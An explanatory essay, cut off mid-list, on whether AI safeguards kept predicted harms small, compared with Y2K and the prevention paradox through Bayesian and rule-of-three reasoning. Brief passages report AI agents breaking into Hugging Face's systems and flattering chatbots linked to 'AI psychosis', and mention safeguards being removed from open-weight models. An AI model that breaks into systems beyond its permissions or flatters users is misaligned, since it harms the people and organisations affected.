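# The Prevention Paradox and Y2K as Analogies for AI Harms That Did Not Arrive

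## What the prevention paradox means and how it reached the AI debate

The prevention paradox, as most people now use the phrase, is the tendency of successful precautions to make a danger look as if it had never been serious. Suppose people take precautions against a predicted disaster, and it does not occur or occurs only on a small scale. The warning may have been wrong and the precautions wasted, or the warning may have been right and the precautions effective.

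The stock example is the Year 2000 problem, or Y2K. To save memory, programmers had long stored years as two digits, and a computer that reads "00" as 1900 may get its sums wrong or stop working. Governments and companies spent years on repairs, and 1 January 2000 passed with only limited faults. i24NEWS's *Y2K bug* gives both explanations of that quiet: some people concluded that the fears had been exaggerated, while specialists credited the repairs. (The broadcaster itself sides with the specialists.)

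Arguments about artificial intelligence divide in the same way. After the chatbot ChatGPT came out in November 2022, researchers, companies and officials warned that AI would flood elections with fake media, help amateurs build biological weapons and automate attacks on software. For roughly three years, little of this happened on the scale they feared. They may have exaggerated, or the safeguards (measures meant to stop AI systems causing harm) may have worked. Companies trained models to refuse dangerous requests, banned abusive accounts and held some systems back from release, while online platforms wrote rules of their own. People who favour the second explanation add that the safeguards now look like overreaction because they worked.

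### Rose's paradox and the popular one

The phrase began in epidemiology, with a different meaning. Geoffrey Rose, a British epidemiologist, described the paradox in 1981 in *Strategy of prevention*, an article on the lessons of cardiovascular disease, and returned to it in 1985 in *Sick individuals and sick populations*. He argued that a measure can greatly benefit a population while offering little to each person who takes part. This is because people at ordinary risk are so numerous that most cases of a disease can come from them, even though each of them is fairly safe.

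Heart attacks illustrate the paradox, here with invented figures. A city has 100,000 middle-aged men. Of these, 5,000 are at high risk, with a 20% chance of a heart attack in the next ten years, and 95,000 are at ordinary risk, with a 4% chance. The high-risk men will have 1,000 heart attacks and the ordinary-risk men 3,800, so almost four in five attacks strike men whom no doctor would have singled out. If all the men change their diet and this cuts everyone's risk by 15%, the city avoids 720 heart attacks, more than the 500 it would avoid by halving the risk of the high-risk men alone. But an ordinary-risk man's chance falls only from 4% to 3.4%. For about 166 of every 167 of these men, ten years of eating differently makes no difference to whether they have a heart attack.

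Nobody in this example misjudges the danger. The city still has 4,080 heart attacks, so there is no absence of harm that people could mistake for evidence that the risk was small. An ordinary man who decides the diet isn't worth it for him may well be right.

The popular sense spread in the spring of 2020. Germany had kept its first wave of Covid-19 fairly small, and critics there complained that the government had overreacted. The virologist Christian Drosten called this a prevention paradox in an interview with the Guardian that April. The same month, the philosopher Maarten Boudry argued in The Conversation that the better people contained the virus, the less they would learn from it. Some writers object that this has little to do with Rose and prefer "preparedness paradox", though General Omar Bradley had used that term before a congressional subcommittee in 1949 to describe a country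 that lacks the money to arm but would be in danger if it did not. A levee is perhaps the clearest physical example of the popular sense. After it has kept the river out for decades, people come to think of the land behind it as free of floods and build houses there.

In both senses, nobody can point to the beneficiary. A man whose diet spared him a heart attack does not know that it did, and a town behind a levee cannot list the floods it avoided. Below, "prevention paradox" has the popular meaning, since people use it that way when they talk about AI, and "Rose's paradox" means the original.

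### What the paradox is not

A self-defeating prophecy is a forecast that fails because people heard it. In the Bible, Jonah tells the people of Nineveh that their city will fall, they mend their ways, and God spares it. The prevention paradox concerns how people interpret such a failure afterward. It would arise in Nineveh if the people's grandchildren forgot why the city was spared and concluded that Jonah's warning had been baseless.

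The false-alarm effect occurs when people respond less to warnings because earlier ones came to nothing. For example, a coastal town evacuates for two hurricanes that turn out to sea, and half the residents stay home when a third approaches. This differs from the prevention paradox, in which people overlook successful prevention, because no precaution turned the first two hurricanes away. The prevention paradox can cause the same loss of response, which is more perverse because people stop listening to someone who was right.

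Some forecasts are simply mistaken. The political scientist John Mueller, who has long argued that experts inflate threats of war, collects several in an essay of 18 September 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (Mueller, 2026). In 1979, it recounts, the scholar Hans Morgenthau declared that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a nuclear war and that he did not believe anything could be done to prevent it. The prevention paradox can apply to a warning that something will happen unless people act. It cannot rescue Morgenthau's forecast, even if deterrence, arms control or the diplomacy that ended the Cold War prevented the war, because he had said that nothing would help.

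Most warnings about AI are conditional or probabilistic, which Mueller notes makes them harder to prove wrong. He writes that if alarmists give AI a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within a decade and humanity survives, they can claim to have been 90% right.

### Y2K on both sides of the argument

Y2K turned up in arguments about AI within months of ChatGPT, and commentators have used it in opposite ways ever since.

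The first way treats Y2K as a scare that came to nothing. In May 2023 a Palo Alto Daily Post opinion piece, *Hype about AI is overblown* (2023), answered the claim that the new chatbots were "bigger than Google" by recalling the "hysteria" of 1998 and 1999. That piece criticised enthusiasm for AI, but columnists soon used the same comparison against fear of it. Briggs, in *AI Is Driving Many Crazy*, describes the people who told him that AI could not be unplugged as Y2K "infected by covid", and holds that AI is only computer models of a kind that has existed for years. On 16 September 2026 Strom (2026), in *The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID*, compared the AI panic to all three and suggested that somebody had planned it in advance and staged the incidents behind it, while admitting that there was no direct proof. Smith's *The A.I. scare is the new Y2K, a new perspective* (2026)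 followed on 8 November, with a line below the headline that urged the nation to modernise "but safely".

Other writers make a similar case with different panics. Townhall's *AI and the Same Old Politicized Hysteria*, a column of 24 September 2026, places AI alarm in a line of panics starting with Paul Ehrlich's 1968 bestseller *The Population Bomb*. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, goes back to a 1964 forecast of an age of famine and calls AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. Such lists record only whether the disaster came. Plant breeders spread high-yield wheat and rice in the decades after those famine forecasts, and the lists leave out the question of how much credit the breeders deserve. Mueller's essay omits Y2K and is less dismissive than its title. He approvingly quotes a New York Times editorial arguing that society can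 restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. If restraint kept the peace, at least some of his alarmists had a point.

The second way treats Y2K as a success that people mistook for a scare. In *New Initials, Old Issues*, a 6 May essay for the Social Science Research Council, Loeb (2026) borrows President Clinton's 1998 phrase and calls Y2K a challenge "successfully met". The forum post *Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment* (alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend) complains that Y2K "often gets portrayed as a false crisis" when much critical infrastructure did fail in testing, where engineers could fix it. The blogger ephektikoi, who worked on the data side of the repairs at a Canadian health ministry, argues in *Y2K* (2 November 2026) that some of the predictions were ridiculous but the problem was real, and that people who sneer at the whole affair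 confuse the two. In this view, concluding that Y2K was a hoax because little went wrong is "backwards reasoning".

Some writers don't fit neatly on one side. Peggy Noonan's late-2023 column, *AI Is the Y2K Crisis, Only This Time It's Real*, takes both. Noonan grants that remedies "may have saved the day", but ends by asking readers to focus on AI as if it were Y2K, "only real". She also passes on an acquaintance's theory, heard over a meal, that the smooth passage into 2000 taught people not to worry about what computers did next, so they accepted addictive and divisive social media without alarm. This would be a harmful result of the prevention paradox, with one averted danger making people less alert to the next, but Noonan offers no evidence that anyone reasoned this way. Willies (2026), in *The AI Scare Is Y2K on Steroids*, takes a third view: the bug was real, but fear of it "created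 a spending frenzy", and corporations are now making money from anxiety about AI in the same way. On this view, a danger can be real and the response to it still far too expensive.

Someone who says that AI is the new Y2K mostly reveals what they think happened in 1999. Even people who agree about 1999 can draw different lessons. Loeb thinks that talk of the end of the world distracts from the way cheap, efficient technical choices become infrastructure that everyone depends on, including people who refuse to use AI. Bryan (2026), in *10 ways the AI Apocalypse Is Not Like Y2K*, doubts that the cases match, because Y2K had a deadline, nobody wanted the bug, and programmers knew the fix, whereas AI risk has no date, millions of people are deliberately trying to make AI more powerful, and nobody has a fix for alignment.

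### The argument in five premises

The argument that safeguards kept AI harms small, and then lost support because the harms were small, combines several claims. Each rests on a different kind of evidence, so they need to be assessed separately.

1. The danger was real: without precautions, the AI systems of the period would have done much more harm than they did.
2. Safeguards were in place on a sufficient scale.
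3. The safeguards, and not something else, kept the harm small.
4. Observers took the quiet as proof that there had been no danger.
5. Support for safeguards fell as a result.

Prevention succeeded, according to premises 1 to 3, but people misread the success and acted on the misreading, according to premises 4 and 5. The paradox requires both parts, and it is possible to accept one without the other. If the safeguards worked and the public understood this, there is no paradox. There is also none if the public was unconcerned and support fell, but the danger had never existed, because the public's reaction was then sensible.

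The argument depends heavily on the word "sufficient" in premise 2. A refusal by one company's chatbot prevents little if the user can get the same answer elsewhere, for instance from an open-weight model. Anyone can download such a model's parameters and therefore remove its safeguards.

Premise 3 is probably the hardest to establish, since many other things might have kept the harm small. Would-be attackers may have lacked the skill or the desire. AI may also have been slow to reach the places where it could do damage. *AI as normal technology*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argues that AI has its effects only when people turn new capabilities into applications and those applications spread through the economy, and that each stage has speed limits. The essay is about AI's impact in general, but the same limits might hold back harm even without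 safeguards.

Examples of people dismissing AI risk are not enough to support premise 4, because people dismiss it for many reasons. The columns of September 2026 fit the premise awkwardly. Townhall's appeared after news that AI agents built by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had broken into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It mentions the break-in before calling the alarm hysteria, so its verdict did not come from an absence of incidents. Premise 5 is a claim about cause and effect, so a drop in support would not be enough to establish it. The drop would have to come from the absence of incidents, and not from, say, party politics or commercial rivalry.

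"Stayed small" refers here to the large harms that people had warned of, such as a stolen election or an engineered epidemic, during roughly 2023 to 2025. It does not mean that AI did no harm. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a report from a Georgetown University research centre that draws on the AI Incident Database, finds that the number of recorded harm incidents surged as use of AI spread, and suggests that existing approaches to prevention may be falling short. These findings challenge both the idea that AI was harmless and the idea that the safeguards were working.

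Serious incidents followed in 2026, including the Hugging Face break-in. They do not by themselves show that premise 1 held for the earlier years, because the systems of 2026 were far more capable. An agent's ability to break into a company in 2026 is weak evidence about what a chatbot could have done in 2023.

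## What the absence of harm can and cannot show

Suppose a company trains its chatbot to refuse requests for malicious software, and a year passes without a major attack that anyone traces to AI. The refusals may have prevented one. But the year would have looked the same if the chatbot had been useless to attackers, if attackers had lacked something else they needed, or if an attack had happened and nobody had noticed. A quiet record, meaning a period in which a predicted harm did not occur or occurred only on a small scale, is not enough to tell these cases apart.

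### Six explanations of a quiet record

The prevention paradox explains the absence of harm only if safeguards worked, meaning that people tried to do harm with AI, or would have tried, and refusals, account bans or delayed releases stopped them. If so, harm should rise once companies drop these measures.

Alternatively, the models may have been too weak to help. A chatbot that gives a would-be poisoner the wrong recipe is harmless whether or not its makers trained it to refuse. Removing the refusals would then change little until a better model came out, so this explanation could hold for the models of 2023 but not for those of 2026.

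Attackers may also have lacked something that AI does not supply. The Knight First Amendment Institute's May 2026 essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that a biological attacker who has the information still needs materials, specialised equipment, and the tacit know-how that people pick up at the bench and seldom write down. Some attackers may have no motive to use AI. A scammer whose own emails already bring in good money, for example, may see no reason to pay for a tool that writes them.

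Slow adoption is another possible explanation for the absence of harm. The Knight First Amendment Institute's earlier essay, *AI as normal technology*, cites a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. If criminals are as slow as everyone else to change how they work, the harm will grow as their habits change.

The harm may be late. Most smokers feel fine for the first ten years. Similarly, a programmer may have pasted insecure code from a chatbot into a product that nobody has attacked yet, and a group building a weapon could need years to finish it.

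Harm may also have occurred without anyone counting it. Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy (2020), in *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory*, proposed keeping systematic records of AI failures, and warned that incidents can go unreported, be missed by whoever compiles the records, or never be noticed. The AI Incident Database relies on news reports, so it contains what journalists chose to cover. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* illustrates the risk of underreporting with two cases from 2026: a May incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal. Both became known only after the July break-in at Hugging Face did.

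People can also put an incident in the wrong category. In *AI #195*, the 19 November 2026 issue of a weekly newsletter, Zvi describes another rise in cyber incidents. Most came with assurances that there had been no attack, and that AI had overloaded the system or a hurried patch had crashed it. He is plainly sarcastic about these assurances, but even if they are all true, the crashes are harms in which AI played a part, and a count of attacks would leave them out.

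Several of these explanations are probably true, and how much each one matters probably differs from one harm to another. For example, spam filters might be the main reason the expected harm from email fraud has not appeared, while a shortage of laboratory skill might be the main reason for biological weapons.

### AI as normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer the most developed rival to the safeguards explanation in *AI as normal technology*. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool, and that people can and should stay in control of it. They don't mean that it is trivial, since they class it with electricity and the internet.

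Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, describe a long causal chain between a rise in capability and its effect on society. They use electricity as an example. Factory owners had access to electric motors for decades before productivity rose much, because the gains came only when they redesigned whole factories around production lines, nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. Narayanan told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that many bottlenecks lie between AI capability and its impacts, "both good and bad" (Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*).

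Neither the predicted disasters nor the predicted economic transformation arrived in 2023 to 2025. The theory's greatest strength is that it explains both absences with one cause. Safeguards could explain only the absence of disasters, because no company was trying to prevent an economic boom.

Narayanan and Kapoor also give a reason to doubt that refusals could have prevented the harm. Whether a request is harmful depends on context that the model usually lacks. In phishing, for example, a criminal sends a fraudulent email to trick someone into giving up a password. The criminal might search social media for an employee's personal details, ask a model to write a persuasive email, and use the stolen password to get into the company. The request to the model doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or theft. The developer could deny the criminal this email only by making the model refuse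 all persuasive emails, which would make it useless to honest customers who want them.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the defences that matter lie further downstream. Email providers filter suspicious messages, browsers block malicious sites, and companies train their staff. Engineers built most of these defences against human criminals, but they also work on AI-written messages. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that automated tools have for years been better than unaided humans at finding security flaws. Anyone, including attackers, could download these tools, but defenders used them too and had better access to their own systems. Software became more secure without governments restricting the tools.

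Narayanan and Kapoor also use the forecasting record. Many people predicted that AI would soon be manipulating elections, and in September 2025 they wrote that this had not materialised, whereas AI companions and the "AI psychosis" that flattering chatbots seem to bring on took most observers by surprise. They take this as a sign that nobody can predict a technology's social effects from its capabilities. However, successful prevention would produce the same pattern, because the harms people predicted and guarded against would stay small, and the trouble would come from harms nobody had guarded against. The record therefore doesn't help us choose between the two explanations.

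The theory is weaker on deliberate misuse, as its proponents acknowledge. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's later essay, an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI, which is a slow process. Slow adoption can therefore explain why AI hasn't transformed accountancy, but it doesn't explain well why a lone criminal hasn't used AI to cause harm. For misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor rely instead on the balance between attack and defence, which can shift. They expect a difficult transition in cybersecurity, with schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies at real risk. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) limits the whole framework to the period before some discontinuity, such as AI systems that improve themselves.

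They also credit safeguards with more than their critics may notice. They say that training a model to refuse can create friction for casual attackers. If most people who might have misused a chatbot in 2023 were casual, this friction could have prevented a lot of misuse. Spam filters are also a precaution. If they kept AI-written fraud low, then prevention worked, even though AI companies deserve little of the credit. In that case, a firm that cancelled its filter because it rarely saw fraud would be making the mistake that the prevention paradox describes.

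### How much a quiet record should change anyone's mind

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, makes the problem more precise. The numbers below are illustrative, but they show which quantities matter. Nobody has measured these quantities for AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can, because forecasters of AI disasters have neither a large class of similar past events, as car insurers do, nor an exact model, as poker players have of the deck.

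Someone starts by thinking AI is as likely to be dangerous as not. They assign a probability of 0.3 to real danger with strong safeguards, 0.2 to real danger with weak safeguards, and 0.5 to no danger. The chance of seeing no harm differs across these three hypotheses. To update on seeing none, they multiply each starting probability by the chance of seeing no harm under that hypothesis, then divide each product by the sum of the three products.

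| Hypothesis | Starting probability | Chance of quiet | Product | Probability after quiet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger, strong safeguards | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.285 | 0.35 |
| Danger, weak safeguards | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.05 |
| No danger | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.495 | 0.60 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.820 | 1.00 |

The probability of danger falls from 0.50 to about 0.40, so people who become somewhat less worried after a quiet period are reasoning correctly. The drop is small because a quiet period is very likely both when there is no danger and when safeguards are strong. The probability of danger with weak safeguards falls the most, from 0.20 to 0.05.

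How far the probability falls depends almost entirely on what the person already thought of the safeguards. Someone who also starts at 0.5 but is certain that the safeguards are strong ends at 0.49, while someone who starts there and is certain that they are weak ends at 0.17. The two can end up far apart after seeing the same three years, although they first agreed on how likely the danger was.

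Suppose a comparator, meaning a similar place, firm, period or system with weaker precautions, has a 0.2 chance of staying quiet if the danger is real and a 0.99 chance if not. Suppose also that, under each hypothesis, its outcome is independent of the protected case's. If the comparator stays quiet too, the probability of danger falls from 0.40 to about 0.12. If it suffers the harm, the probability rises to about 0.98. The comparator's outcome therefore changes the probability far more than the protected case's quiet record does.

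Real comparators are rarely completely unprotected. A firm with no safeguards of its own may benefit from its neighbours', for example if other companies have already banned the worst offenders or if the same spam filters protect its customers. If we therefore raise the comparator's chance of showing no harm under real danger from 0.2 to 0.7, a quiet comparator lowers the probability of danger only to about 0.32, while a harmed one still raises it to about 0.95. Partial protection makes a quiet comparator much weaker evidence of safety but hardly changes how strongly a harmed one indicates danger.

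The independence assumption also matters. If both the protected case and the comparator were quiet because criminals everywhere were satisfied with their old methods, the second quiet record partly repeats the first and should not be counted in full.

### The rule of three

Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 article *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* gives a simple way to calculate how much risk could remain after a run of uneventful trials. Under their rule of three, if an event has not occurred in any of *n* trials, we can be 95% confident that its chance of occurring in a given trial is at most about 3 in *n*.

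*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) explains the derivation to surgeons. If the chance of a disaster in each operation is *p*, the chance of *n* operations in a row without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls as *p* rises. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives a value very close to 3/*n* when *n* is above 30. The paper applies the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The highest risk consistent with these results ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the series.

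For AI, each month can be treated as a trial. Thirty-six months without a disaster, roughly the three years after ChatGPT came out, are compatible with a chance of about 8% a month. At that rate, the chance of at least one disaster in the following year would be about 63%.

This is an upper limit on the risk with the safeguards in place, not on what the risk would have been without them. The rule also assumes that the monthly chance of harm stays constant. That is reasonable for a surgeon doing the same operation on similar patients but not for AI, because the models of late 2025 were much more capable than those of early 2023. If only the last 12 of the 36 months had models good enough to cause the harm, the other 24 provide no evidence about the risk from such models, and the limit rises to about 22% a month.

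When no harm has been observed, the estimated risk also depends heavily on prior assumptions. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, revisit an example from the 1983 article, in which a hospital replaces a dye used in X-ray imaging. The old dye caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. The new one has caused none in 167. By the rule of three, its risk could be as high as 1.8%, twelve times that of the old dye. But a doctor who expects the two dyes to be about equally risky, and is 95% sure that the new one is less than five times as risky, gets an upper limit of 0.11%. Both calculations use the same patients, but the second also uses knowledge of the old dye, and AI has no comparable predecessor with a known risk.

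Winkler and his co-authors also warn against treating the upper limit as a careful estimate. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Because the programme had never produced a false positive, someone trying to be conservative might use the rule-of-three limit as the false-positive rate, which gives Casey a 1.8% chance of having the disorder. Winkler and his co-authors used their best estimate of the rate and got 5.3%, so the seemingly cautious choice made the disorder look about a third as likely. An official who took 8% a month as the actual remaining risk from AI could make a similar mistake, concluding that safeguards had achieved little and could be dropped.

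### Whether anyone can test the argument

In an old joke, a man in London snaps his fingers to keep elephants away and takes their absence as proof that the snapping works. Their absence is not evidence for his method, because there would be no elephants in London even if he stopped.

Critics say that people who credit AI safeguards for the absence of harm are in the same position. They can take an absence of harm as proof that the precautions worked and any harm as proof that more were needed. An argument that every outcome supports is unfalsifiable, and it can justify any precaution, however burdensome. Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995. According to a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, its first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any information online about how to make a bomb, though the version that passed covered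 only people who knowingly aided a crime. Had the first draft become law, its supporters could have credited it for any later absence of bombings.

The objection is right that the absence of harm is weak evidence on its own, as the small change from 0.50 to 0.40 shows. But anyone can test the man's theory by asking him to stop snapping, or by visiting a street where nobody snaps. The claim that AI safeguards worked also has implications for places and times without them, which researchers can check in at least five ways.

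Researchers can look for comparators, cases where there were fewer precautions. Historians of Y2K have countries that did little about the bug, and AI has open-weight models. The Knight First Amendment Institute's later essay puts the gap between the best models and those that are widely available at a few months at most. Even if the gap was much longer in 2023, say 18 months, by late 2024 people could have downloaded a model as capable as the best from early 2023 and removed its safeguards. If there was still no disaster in 2025, refusals in the early-2023 models were probably not what had prevented one. This reasoning doesn't cover the newest models, because no equally capable model without safeguards has been available for long.

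Defenders of a precaution can count the faults it found or the attempts it blocked. An engineer who sets a computer's clock forward to 2000 and watches the payroll program crash has found something that would have gone wrong. Blocked requests to a chatbot are less convincing, because many come from curious or joking users, and many of the serious ones would have failed anyway. The company that counts them also has an interest in reporting a large number. Near misses, events that could have been disasters but weren't, are also hard to interpret. After a chemical tank explodes, investigators find earlier warning signs, but they seldom check whether the tanks that never exploded had just as many.

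Aliman and colleagues suggest a more systematic use of near misses, based on what they call downward counterfactuals. The analyst takes a real incident and asks how it could plausibly have turned out worse. One of their incidents is a fraud in which a criminal cloned the voice of a British company's chief executive and stole about $243,000. Here the analyst might ask how much the same call would have cost a company with no limit on urgent payments. The answer depends on the analyst's judgment of what is plausible, so the method is better for finding where to look for danger than for estimating how much there was.

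Researchers can run trials with the safeguards removed. They give one group an unrestricted model and another only the tools it already had, set both a harmful task or a harmless stand-in for one, and measure the difference in results, called the uplift. This is the most direct way to tell effective safeguards from weak models, since if a model gives no help without its refusals, the refusals were unnecessary. But the task in a trial can be too easy. The Knight First Amendment Institute's first essay criticises persuasion experiments in which participants merely said whether they believed a claim, or gave up a £20 bonus to charity. Many people give to charity voluntarily, so these experiments reveal little about whether AI could talk anyone into something dangerous.

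Safeguards cannot have caused a drop in harm that began before they were introduced. If a company tightens its rules in March and abuse falls in April, that is some evidence that the rules worked, though abuse might have been falling for other reasons. The evidence is stronger if the company applies the rules in one country in March and in another in September, and abuse falls each time in the country that has just received them. Coincidence is then an unlikely explanation.

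Scientists can sometimes judge a risk by measuring its mechanism. In early 2025 astronomers put the chance that asteroid YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 2%. They didn't have to wait until 2032 to find out whether it would, because further measurements of its orbit settled the question. Scientists can also use the chemistry of the ozone layer to calculate what would have happened if nobody had acted to protect it. Software is partly similar, since an engineer can show that a particular flaw lets an intruder in. Nobody has a comparable calculation of how many attacks a chatbot's refusals prevent, because that depends on what the people it refused would have done if it had answered.

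Of these tests, safeguard-free trials and measured mechanisms are mostly evidence about whether the danger was real, while timing and blocked attempts are mostly evidence about whether the safeguards reduced it. Comparators can be evidence about both. To avoid the reasoning in the elephant joke, a defender of safeguards has to say in advance what the tests should find, for instance by naming the unprotected systems that should come to harm. A defender who waits for the results and then finds a reason to count each unharmed comparator as protected is changing the 0.2 in the worked example to 0.99, and no result could count against them.

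Passing the tests would not justify every precaution either. Narayanan and Kapoor want stronger justification for measures that restrict people because of anticipated harm, particularly when the burden falls on companies that make a tool rather than the criminals who misuse it. Someone who accepts that safeguards kept harm small can still agree with them.

### The anti-preparedness paradox

People who take no precautions usually come to no harm either, and they can conclude that they were right. A blog post of March 2025, *The Anti-Preparedness Paradox*, illustrates this with two civilisations. Civilisation A spends heavily on tracking and deflecting asteroids, no asteroid hits it, and it judges the policy a success. Civilisation B spends nothing. If no asteroid comes, it also judges its policy a success, and if one does come, nobody is left to judge. So nobody in B ever judges the policy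 a failure, however foolish it is. The post concludes that we should be highly sceptical of neglect as a strategy for risks to humanity's existence.

Some invented numbers show how strong the effect is. If the chance of an asteroid strike is 1 in 1,000 each year, about 90% of unprepared civilisations will get through a century unharmed. If the chance is 1 in 20, fewer than 1% will, but the survivors will have the same record of a century without harm. The post relates this to the "anthropic shadow", the idea that observers underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that would have prevented them from existing. Philosophers disagree about how much survivors should discount their own history for this reason.

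A has deflected asteroids that were on course to hit it, so A and B are not quite as evenly matched as their verdicts suggest. Those asteroids are evidence of the "attempts blocked" kind, and B could find the same ones with a telescope.

The full paradox needs a disaster that leaves no observers. A stolen election or a crippled hospital network would leave plenty, so this selection effect doesn't apply to the harms that people expected from AI in 2023 to 2025. Luck still might. A company that released a powerful model with few safeguards and saw no disaster may have judged the risk correctly or may have been lucky. The worked example allows for this by giving an unprotected comparator a 0.2 chance of escaping harm even when the danger is real. That is a large allowance for one comparator, but five independent ones would all escape harm only about 3 times in 10,000. No such comparison is possible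 for human extinction, since there is only one civilisation to observe.

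## Y2K: repairs, failures and the countries that did less

A program that stores years as two digits calculates ages correctly as long as both dates fall in the same century. For someone born in 1950, it calculates 99 − 50 = 49 in 1999, but 00 − 50 = −50 in 2000. The fault had already affected a few very old people before then. In 1992, 104-year-old Mary Bandar of Winona, in the United States, was invited to join a class for four-year-olds because a computer had calculated her age as 92 − 88 = 4. Thomas (2017) tells this story in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, a lecture at Gresham College in London. Martyn Thomas, a software engineer, led the international Y2K services of the consulting firm Deloitte & Touche in the 1990s, so he had direct knowledge of the repairs and worked for a firm that sold them.

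A computer that calculates −50 may stop, carry on unharmed because nothing important depends on the result, or store the wrong number and pass it to other systems. Loeb notes that people could rarely predict which would happen. The blogger ephektikoi, in *Y2K*, worries most about the wrong number. Staff notice a crash within minutes, but wrong numbers can cause refused claims and mistaken payments for weeks.

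Programmers first used two-digit years to save storage. A US federal standard made the practice official in 1968, setting a six-digit date and providing for a four-digit year only where records covered more than one century. The computer scientist Robert Bemer published the first warning in 1971, urging "extreme caution", and wrote in 1979 that programs might fail in 2000. Few managers acted on his warnings before the mid-1990s.

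### Repairing the dates

Organisations first had to find out which systems they owned, and many had no complete list. Thomas once spoke to sixty IT directors from one large British group, and none was confident they could rebuild their key systems without introducing errors. Programmers then had to find the dates, which might be part of an account number or used to sort records.

The most thorough repair was to expand every year to four digits in every program, file and database. This removed the ambiguity permanently, but it required coordinated changes to any system that exchanged data with the repaired one, sometimes along a whole supply chain.

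A cheaper repair was "windowing". Programmers left the two-digit years in the data and added a rule for reading them, such as 00 to 19 mean 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 mean 1920 to 1999. The program then calculates the right age in 2000 for the person born in 1950. But if one company's window ends at 19 and its supplier's ends at 29, the company's program reads "25" as 1925 and the supplier's reads it as 2025. The rule also expires, because a program with the first company's window reads 2020 as 1920. Thomas says that nobody knows how many such systems have yet to fail.

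Many companies replaced their old systems instead of repairing them, often on the advice of suppliers and consultants who earned more that way. Customers usually added new features, so projects ran late, and some companies cut testing short to meet the deadline. Thomas blames a botched replacement for the troubles of an Australian utility that could no longer issue accurate bills, ran out of money and had to be rescued by the state government.

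Engineers tested a system by setting its clock to the last minutes of 1999 and watching what happened. They could do this before making any repairs, so an organisation could easily find out what would happen if it did nothing. The forum post *Y2K*, which comments on Thomas's lecture, suggests that this must have been the decisive difference from Covid-19, when politicians had no such preview.

### What the repairs cost

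Nobody kept common accounts, so every total is an estimate. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, which oversaw American preparations, collects several of these estimates. The Australian figure comes from the most thorough sceptical account, *The Y2K scare* (2005), by the economist John Quiggin.

| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Amount |
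|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | US government and business | about $100 billion |
| International Data Corporation (IDC) | United States | $134 billion |
| Gartner, a consultancy | United States | $150–225 billion |
| IDC | World | $320 billion |
| A Newsweek journalist | World | $500 billion |
| Australian government | Australia | A$12 billion |

Gartner had forecast worldwide spending of $300 billion to $600 billion. Thomas gives $300 billion to $500 billion but says the range is not well supported by evidence. Quiggin suspects that even the Australian figure is too high, because the federal government, which was more systematic than most, spent only about A$544 million.

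These totals include replacements as well as repairs. The Commerce Department pointed out in November 1999 that some of the money went on equipment that firms would have bought later anyway. A firm that replaced a computer in 1999 instead of 2001 lost two years' use of the old machine, so the full price of the new one should not be counted as the cost of the precaution. Some of the other spending was wasted. According to Thomas, certain suppliers refused to certify equipment that they knew had never contained a clock, which forced their customers to upgrade.

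Automated tools also cut the price of repairing software to a few pennies per line of code, from estimates of $1 to $2 in 1996, so organisations that started late paid much less for the same work. People had expected the price to exceed $4 by 1998 as skilled programmers became scarce.

### What people predicted

Peter de Jager, a Canadian, was the best-known of the engineers who raised the alarm. He noticed the two-digit years on his first day as an IBM operator in 1977, and a manager told him to relax because the trouble was 23 years away. His three-page 1993 article was about date calculations but was titled "Doomsday 2000". His first estimate of the repair bill, $50 billion to $70 billion, was far too low.

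Engineers mostly warned about problems with systems such as payrolls, insurance renewals and payment cards, and said repairs would take years. Popular predictions went much further. Some people stored water and tinned food for "the end of the world as we know it", a phrase common enough to have its own abbreviation. The Christian writer Gary North predicted the collapse of modern society. Quiggin notes that officials largely ignored such writers but benefited from them, because anyone who favoured a huge repair programme could look moderate by comparison.

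Consultants made forecasts that sounded more sober but were also wrong. Forrester Research predicted that 300 of the world's largest corporations would have serious failures in critical systems, according to Archives of IT. The worst errors concerned embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, pumps and medical devices. The New York Review of Books put their number at about 50 billion. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts projected that 2% to 3% would fail, or at least a billion chips. By the last quarter of 1999, according to the Senate committee, test results suggested a failure rate of 0.001%, or about 500,000 chips.

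Experts were not immune to fear either. The Irish Times' *Q. Are you still banging on about Y2K?* reported a survey in which 11% of American technology executives were buying generators and woodstoves. Ross Anderson, a computer security specialist at Cambridge University, had bought a secluded house with a stove and a well in 1996, partly with the bug in mind. Anderson (1999), in *The Millennium Bug*, repeats the odds that he gave a university seminar in July 1998:

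- a 5% chance of serious national disruption, such as power cuts lasting more than 48 hours;
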